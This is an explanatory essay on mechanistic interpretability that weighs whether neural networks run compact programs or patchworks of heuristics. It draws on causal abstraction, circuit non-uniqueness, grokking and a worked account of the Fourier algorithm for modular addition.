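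The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, the left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and a single weight can control how far the mouth opens. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network's features seemed disordered only because they had examined neurons individually, but the disorder remained when they analysed combinations of neurons.

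This result fits poorly with the program view, because the same architecture could implement a more compact solution that training didn't produce. But the task did little to favor a compact solution. The training examples covered every pixel, so the network never had to handle an unseen input, and two separate halves worked as well as one shared mechanism.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three trials. A shared procedure for adding shouldn't depend on the objects. They acknowledge that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the internal fractures may remain. The skull example shows that this is possible, but only examining the newer models' internals can establish it.

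### Long programs and early stages

Supporters of the program view can reply that a set of rules is itself a program, though a long one. In Othello, a move is legal when a straight run of squares has the empty square being played at one end, one of the player's own discs at the other, and only opposing discs, at least one, in between. The board has 960 possible runs of this kind, counting both directions and excluding those whose empty end would be one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. A programmer could check them all with a short loop, but a network that ran the same checks in parallel would look like a collection of 960 unrelated rules.

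The network also has too few layers to run the obvious algorithm, which updates the board after each move, for a full game. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, and this one has eight. Local rules that run in parallel may be close to the best available solution.

If any set of rules counts as a program, however, the program view excludes nothing. A better test is whether a short description can generate the rules. A network that makes the same complete check for every run would have learned the loop in an unrolled form. A network with missing checks, different shortcuts in different places and later corrections would need a description nearly as long as the list of rules. The A4 neuron skips part of the check, which suggests the second kind of network, but nobody has described enough of the network's rules to tell which kind it is.

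Another reply is that researchers may have examined some networks too early. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. It fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and rose only around step 79,000, a delayed rise called grokking. Someone who stopped at step 10,000 would have seen a network that had only memorised its examples, though traces of the later regular patterns were already forming.

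Sheppard and colleagues also sped up the process by rewarding the network for activity that a second network could compress, which made it generalise about twelve times sooner in the median case. The same method produced more regular representations in networks that draw images, so fractured representations are not inevitable in gradient-based training. Narrow rules may give way to general mechanisms in other networks too, but one small arithmetic task isn't enough to establish how often this happens. The reply also needs a limit on how much training it allows, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any patchwork of rules.

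### Uneven failure

The two views differ most clearly in the errors they predict. If a network runs many narrow rules, it may handle one input and fail on another that needs the same steps, as the four multiplication rules do with 7 × 8 and 7 × 9. Failures should be concentrated where training examples were rare, because training was least likely to add rules for those cases. If the network instead uses one procedure for all inputs, a rare combination should be no harder than a common one with the same steps, and a fault in a shared step should affect every input that uses it.

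The Manhattan detours and GPT-3's geese fit the first pattern. A newer Othello result is harder to interpret. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, a stricter standard than whether its top choice is legal. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Gaps in a set of rules would produce this rise, because late positions are more varied than openings, but so would a single procedure whose small errors build up as the game gets longer.

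A more decisive experiment would remove one local pattern from the training data, such as a diagonal run that makes H3 legal, and keep games in which H3 is legal for other reasons. A network with separate rules for each pattern should fail on that diagonal and do well elsewhere, while a network with a shared check should handle the missing diagonal as well as any other. Removing the games that open on C5 could not distinguish between these two kinds of network, because it left the local patterns in place.

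## The view that a circuit fits more than one program

Supporters of the program view and the heuristics view both assume that a network's parts determine which procedure it runs. Researchers who think a circuit can fit more than one program doubt this, even for a circuit that passes every test. Philosophers raised the same doubt about ordinary physical objects before anyone applied it to neural networks.

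### Rocks, walls and lists

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. Call its conditions during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. Then define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any other sequence of states. In 1990 John Searle similarly claimed that one could describe his wall as running the word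 processor WordStar.

Chalmers objects that such a mapping covers only what happened, while a genuine mapping must also hold for states that did not occur. A machine's rules apply even to states it never reached during those seven minutes, and they hold however it got into a state. The rock might have done something different in the fourth minute if the weather had changed. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that over a limited period every such object reproduces a program's trace, the sequence of states in a single run. But a trace is not enough for a neural network, because a record of one run doesn't show what the network would do with other inputs.

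Chalmers then shows that his own condition is still too weak. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives but keeps a list of all its inputs, while a second machine works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. Every possible list puts the first device in a different state, so each of these states can be labelled with the state the second machine would have reached after the same inputs. With a small addition to cover any remaining states, the labels are correct for every possible input. The first device therefore meets his condition for running the prime-testing program, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

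Chalmers's solution is to require that each of a program's variables correspond to its own physical region, and that the system respond correctly to any combination of their values. Keeping a list no longer helps, because combining parts from different runs produces states whose labels are wrong. He calculates that a three-part device could get around this requirement only by tripling in size at every step, which would make it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

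### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers can apply this test directly to neural networks, because they can create states that would never occur naturally. The formal version is causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it using a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. The test has four steps:

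1. Run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3. The partial sum is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6. The partial sum is 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but set the partial sum to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on 4, 5, 6, save the activation at L, and put it into a run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

This swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the network matches the algorithm for every pair, and the location that stores z passes the same test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the percentage that match.

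The choice of pairs matters. Each digit in 4, 5, 6 is 3 higher than the corresponding digit in 1, 2, 3, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The swap above therefore can't show which two digits the network adds first, but a swap with 4, 6, 9 can:

| What L stores | Output after a swap with 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap with 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
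| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Real networks rarely match one row exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these orders of addition in GPT-2 small and treats them as only partly faithful descriptions. But the test can tell networks apart. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks trained on logic problems in English. The one that solved 88% of new problems partly matched the intended algorithm, while the one that solved 46% showed no such structure.

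A variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Swapping either neuron's activation changes both p and q. But half the sum of the two activations is p, and half their difference is q, so a researcher can convert the activations into p and q, swap only p, and convert back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches for such reversible conversions, called alignment maps, among rotations of a layer's activations. Using alignment maps makes the test usable on real networks but drops Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own region.

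### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Often more than one label fits a neuron. For example, if a neuron's activation equals the number of its two inputs that are 1, an analyst can call it OR by counting activations of 1 and 2 as "on", or AND by counting only 2. The labels also have to fit the neurons before and after it. Even with that constraint, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

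They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for ways to map each onto the network that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

Two different algorithms can both fit the same hand-built network for XOR. One checks whether "the first input alone or the second alone" is 1, and the other checks whether "at least one input, but not both" is 1. The network's first hidden layer has one neuron each for "first alone", "second alone" and "both". In the next layer, one neuron adds up all three, which gives "at least one", and another copies "both". The network subtracts the copy from the sum and outputs 1 if the result is above ½.

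| Input | First alone | Second alone | Both | Either | Both (copy) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Putting the "first alone" neuron's value from a run on 10 into a run on 11 makes the next layer hold 2 and 1 and changes the answer to 1, as "first alone or second alone" predicts. Putting in the copy of "both" from the run on 10 instead makes the next layer hold 1 and 0 and also changes the answer to 1, as "either but not both" predicts. All the other swaps match the algorithms' predictions too, so both algorithms are perfect causal abstractions of the network.

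These two algorithms don't really conflict, because a longer description of the network contains both. But Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They also count two circuits as different if they differ by a single connection, so their totals probably overstate how many fundamentally different accounts fit a network. The totals still show that a perfect score doesn't identify a unique explanation.

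As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. The median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations than these networks do. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

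### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, in three models with between one and two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which often changed the answer from Scar to Simba.

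The full group was rarely necessary. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. A claim that particular neurons produce the answer can therefore be true of other neurons too. But the neurons' effects were mostly additive, so the subsets may be interchangeable parts of one mechanism rather than separate programs.

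Studies of whole circuits disagree about whether different circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits with different parts did the same job in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If circuits are interchangeable, researchers may be unsure only about where a computation takes place, but otherwise their choice of analysis can affect which computation they find.

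### When the map does the work

Even with the network and the location fixed, the alignment map leaves a great deal of freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
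- Each layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Since a layer's activation identifies the input, the map can act as a lookup table that assigns each activation the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can supply an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the algorithm's predicted answer. This is much like Chalmers's device with the list, whose complete record of inputs could stand in for the states of any machine with the same behaviour.

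Sutter and colleagues then trained neural networks as alignment maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. The maps achieved perfect accuracy on interchange interventions even in Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

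This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The untrained models could not, so the maps must have supplied much of the procedure. But training may not find a map even if one exists. In another task, an algorithm that only stored the first object scored around 50% with every kind of map, even in networks that solved the task almost perfectly.

### Simple maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't contain a complicated procedure. In the experiment with names, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training. The more powerful maps needed fewer layers as training went on, which suggests that training made the relevant information easier to extract.

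Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. A researcher who tried only linear maps could miss such variables. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pre-trained language model, but a search restricted to linear maps is poorly suited to finding one. If more complex maps are allowed, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable.

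Linear maps can also find variables the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a false rule of English grammar, under which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. Suppose a direction G has the value −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but nothing later in the network uses it. Another direction, P, makes the verb plural if its value is above ½. P is 0 for both subjects, so the network correctly uses a singular verb for both.

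We can also describe the same two directions by G + P and G − P. Both values are −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". If we replace only G + P in the "man" run with its value from the "woman" run, the values become 1 and −1. Converting back gives G = 0 and P = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb only because of the map.

Sutter and colleagues found such a map in a real Pythia model, and another in Llama 3.1 8B for a much more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping this variable changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, the sum without the carried 1. But when they removed the map's two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. That alone could mean that other parts of the model took over, but the geometry also matched the verb example, with one direction separating the inputs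 and a perpendicular one changing the output. These results support the position of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) that causal abstraction is necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

### Simple explanations and new inputs

Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation that passes the tests. This rules out circuits with unnecessary parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation still remained for their networks. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where two equally minimal explanations are mirror images, so no preference that treats mirror images alike can choose between them. Preferring simplicity could also bias the dispute between programs and heuristics,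 because if a network uses redundant, untidy rules, the simplest explanation that passes the tests may be wrong.

A stricter test is whether the explanation works on inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. In the experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues trained a powerful map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. A map that works like a lookup table would do badly on this test because it has no entries for new names.

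Testing explanations on new inputs has limits too. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there may be no new ones to test. New inputs must also differ from the old ones in a relevant way, since the false grammar rule passed on sentences not used to train the map. If an explanation fails on unfamiliar inputs, researchers still have to work out whether it was wrong from the start or the network switched to another mechanism.

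### Several valid descriptions

One can also accept that a network runs many programs at once. Chalmers points out that one computer can run several programs, and that a program can run inside another. Geiger and colleagues go further and define running an algorithm relative to a chosen class of alignment maps. They accept that if the class has no limits, every network that meets the theorem's conditions runs every algorithm for its task. They treat whether an algorithm is a good explanation as a separate question, which depends on whether it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

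One example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the child first judges whether each pair matches and then compares the judgments, the same procedure should work with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell up from down. A mapping that covers only the original pictures gives no reason to expect this.

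This reply works well for the hand-built XOR network, where both algorithms describe real steps, but it makes "the network computes this program" a weak claim. A long list of narrow rules may be an equally valid description of the same network, so showing that a program fits is no longer evidence against the heuristics view. Supporters of the program view would also have to show that their program predicts the network's successes and errors on new inputs better than the list does.

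## Modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights

The small transformer that Furman cites, which does modular addition, is the best-understood case of a circuit that looks like an algorithm. Researchers have written nearly every step of its calculation as a formula and checked the formula against the weights. Any weakness in this evidence therefore matters for the general claim that networks compute programs.

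### The task and the delay

In addition modulo 113, the numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The input is "a b =", and the network outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

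The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest for thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs). After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had already reported such delays in *Grokking*, the paper that named them. In their most extreme example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps, showed almost no sign of generalising before step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to get the unseen examples right. Less data made the delay longer. On a task that involved combining permutations, when the network had 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

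Power and colleagues also saw hints of what the networks had learned. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a ring.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the ring is for. The network places each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, and at frequency 14 they go round 14 times. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles:

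1. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
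4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The third step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer and can serve as weights. The second step is harder, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. No step subtracts 113 when the sum gets too large, because an angle that passes a full turn wraps around.

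A smaller version can be worked by hand. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and start with frequency 1. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the same method gives a sine of 0.97. These are the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. Comparing them with the coordinates of every possible answer gives the scores in the first row below:

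| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. Frequency 2 puts different numbers next to each other on the circle, so it gives high scores to different wrong answers. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.40.

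### Why several frequencies

Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At any frequency, the numbers are evenly spaced around the circle, so some wrong answer is always 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 14, the answers that are off by 8 are this close, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn end 1/113 short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answers score −0.99, so adding the two scores separates them clearly from the right answer.

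The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, get about 2.6.

A network could also widen a tiny gap by multiplying all its scores by a huge number, but that takes large weights. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights by shrinking every weight a little at each step. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) calculated that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found that networks using a single frequency were rare and had poor gaps.

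### Evidence from the weights

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves with up to 56 different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five of them. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the weights that lead from the neurons to the answers with an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

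This shows that the network stores numbers as waves, but not that it combines the waves according to the formula. To check how it combines them, the researchers measured the neurons' activity along the ten directions that the output weights read. One of the directions for frequency 14 carried 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is nearly a multiple of the formula for cos(w(a + b)). In each of the ten directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variation.

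Single neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of at most two sines or cosines, all of the same frequency, explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 0.00000012 |
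| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions of neuron activity | 5.27 |

For comparison, giving every answer the same probability produces a loss of about 4.7. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not.

The network did slightly better without the parts that the formula leaves out, which suggests that those parts were mostly noise. The improvement has no practical importance, because the network was already almost perfect. The last row matters more, because it shows that the network has no backup method.

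Nanda and colleagues had to guess the algorithm before they could test it, so they may have found waves because they were looking for them. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes an automated method that makes no assumption about the form of the computation. In three transformers trained on addition modulo 53, the method found small sets of directions in which the activity rotates, and ablation showed that these directions were necessary and sufficient. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in four more runs of their network, each with three or four key frequencies, which differed between runs.

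### How the algorithm forms

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, which measures how well the algorithm works alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, which measures how well the network does without the algorithm. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that once they understood the final network, they could easily explain what had happened during training.

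"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides training into three phases. During memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, up to about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose again, so the network was coming to depend on the algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss began to fall, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor because the memorised solution still added noise. During cleanup, up to about epoch 14,000, the memorised solution disappeared and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, after thousands of epochs of gradual progress.

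Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Memorising takes more weight for every additional pair, while the algorithm needs no more as pairs are added. Once a network gets all its training pairs right, weight decay favours whichever solution reaches a given loss with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes two competing families of circuits in modular addition, one that memorises and one that generalises.

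Their other experiments fit this explanation. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 20% or less had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has fewer pairs to memorise, the researchers had to use five times as much weight decay. Without any regularisation (weight decay or another pressure towards simpler solutions), their networks never generalised.

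Furman points out that the lookup table and the algorithm both fit the training examples, so something else about training must favour the algorithm. If it is weight decay, which the researchers added themselves, the result is weaker evidence of what training does in general.

However, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that weight decay isn't necessary. A network that gets every training pair right can still lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. Eventually the correct logit is so much larger than the others that rounding errors make the loss exactly zero, and the network stops learning. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Their networks then learned to add modulo 113 from 40% of the pairs without any regularisation, even though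 their weights grew considerably.

They also removed the delay by changing the input. When they encoded each number as a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of giving it an input of its own, memorising became harder and accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together. Grokking therefore depends partly on how researchers present the numbers, and a network can learn to add without it.

The boundary between memorising and generalising is also less sharp than the three phases suggest. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97, with up to 30% of the training answers replaced by wrong ones. The networks trained on the most wrong answers got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right. Swaroop then measured the main frequency of each neuron's weights and its phase, which is where the wave starts in its cycle. Replacing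 the learned weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy to 95.8%.

Swaroop chose the shape of the ideal waves, so they add some information that the failed networks lacked. But the frequencies and phases came from the networks and already had the relationship that the algorithm needs. Swaroop also got substantial accuracy this way from networks that had only just finished memorising. A network that fails on nearly every new input can therefore contain most of an algorithm, so failure on new inputs is weaker evidence against the program view than it seems.

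None of this explains why training produces waves, a question that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also raises. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow during training, but one that starts out larger, with its input and output phases better aligned, grows faster and soon dominates the neuron. Weight decay later removes the others. The neuron learns waves because of the task, but which frequencies it ends up with depends on its random initial weights.

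### The missing step in the MLP layer

Nanda and colleagues did not fully explain the second step of the algorithm, where the network has to multiply. Attention can do part of the multiplication, because a head multiplies each value vector by the attention paid to its position. In their network, the attention paid to a was close to ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The values were also waves, so the result contained products such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

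But only two of the four heads worked this way, one for frequency 35 and one for frequency 52. The other two mainly amplified the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP layer, whose ReLU neurons can't multiply their inputs directly. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

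*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a simpler network adds modulo 59. Its attention heads always give a and b equal weight, so they can't multiply the two together. The MLP layer receives the average of the two embeddings. The average of cos(wa) and cos(wb) equals cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2), and the sines have the same form. These expressions already contain a + b, but at half the required angle, so the layer has to double the angle.

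Leave aside the factor that depends on a − b for the moment, and write θ for the half angle w(a + b)/2. A neuron with phase φ then has the activation max(0, cos(θ + φ)). Yip and colleagues found that its weight for answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. The neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over all phases:

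∫ max(0, cos(θ + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. The network estimates the integral, which is the area under a curve, by adding up thin rectangles, one from each neuron. The method works because cutting off the negative half of a wave leaves a shape that contains a wave of twice the original frequency. The doubled phases in the output weights pick out that wave, and everything else cancels.

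For the four key frequencies of the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by only 3–5%. To measure how much their explanation simplified the layer, Yip and colleagues used a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by which a better understanding of a network should allow a shorter proof of how well it performs. Without any understanding, one can only run the layer on all 3,481 pairs. With the integral, they could prove from the weights alone that the error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are far above the true error because they had no efficient way to account for errors that cancel, but any bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of the layer's behavior.

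The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero for some pairs (a, b), and for those pairs a frequency contributes almost nothing to the right answer. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which makes up for this. Someone who kept only the main wave in each neuron would have dismissed a useful part of the mechanism as noise.

The explanation also doesn't cover every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting points, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In those 100, 82% of the key frequencies had integration errors below 10%. The original network of Nanda and colleagues differs in having learned attention, and researchers have found that such differences in design can lead to different algorithms. The integral is therefore a plausible account of that network's MLP layer,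 but it hasn't been demonstrated there.

He and colleagues derived a more specific prediction for neurons that square their input instead of using ReLU. If the phases are balanced and all frequencies are equally common, the noise from single neurons cancels except at two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, where a and b are the numbers being added. Each has a peak half as high as the right answer's. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these wrong answers are 3 and 1. Predicting which wrong answers should come closest makes an explanation much easier to refute than if it only described successes.

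### Results on the five tests

The network has clear intermediate variables, the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and researchers know which directions carry them. Its steps also compose, because the output weights use the sums computed earlier. The network shows less reuse. It uses the same embedding for a and b, but the architecture requires this. It repeats the same procedure for each frequency with separate neurons, such as the 44 for frequency 14, much as the parity chain uses separate copies of XOR.

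The network succeeded on more than 8,900 unseen pairs, so it was not using a pure lookup table. But each number had appeared in each position in about 34 training pairs, so the unseen pairs were new combinations of familiar numbers. The network has no input for 113 or any larger number, so these experiments could not show whether it had learned something as general as an ordinary addition routine, which works for numbers of any length.

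The ablations support the algorithm on the fifth test, but a partial swap would be more demanding. In the modulo 7 example, the swap would keep the frequency 1 values from 5 + 4, whose answer is 2, and take the frequency 2 values from a run whose answer is 4. The formula predicts scores of 1.25 for answer 1, 0.78 for answer 4 and 0.10 for answer 2, so the network should answer 1. That answer is wrong for both sums, and a rival explanation would be unlikely to predict it by luck.

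The algorithm partly resembles a set of heuristics, in that the network's output comes from adding five imperfect scores. The score from frequency 14, for example, is almost the same for the right answer and for one that is off by 8. But all five scores follow a single formula with different values of k, and each applies to every input. Because one short description generates all the rules, the algorithm is a program rather than a collection of separate heuristics.

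It is less clear how far the result extends. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their network solves a simple task with a single circuit, and that analysing it took a lot of manual work. Multiplication looks like a second success. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies, and concluded that they ran a different, less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the earlier analysis had put the numbers in the wrong order. Multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the same few clean frequencies appear as in addition.

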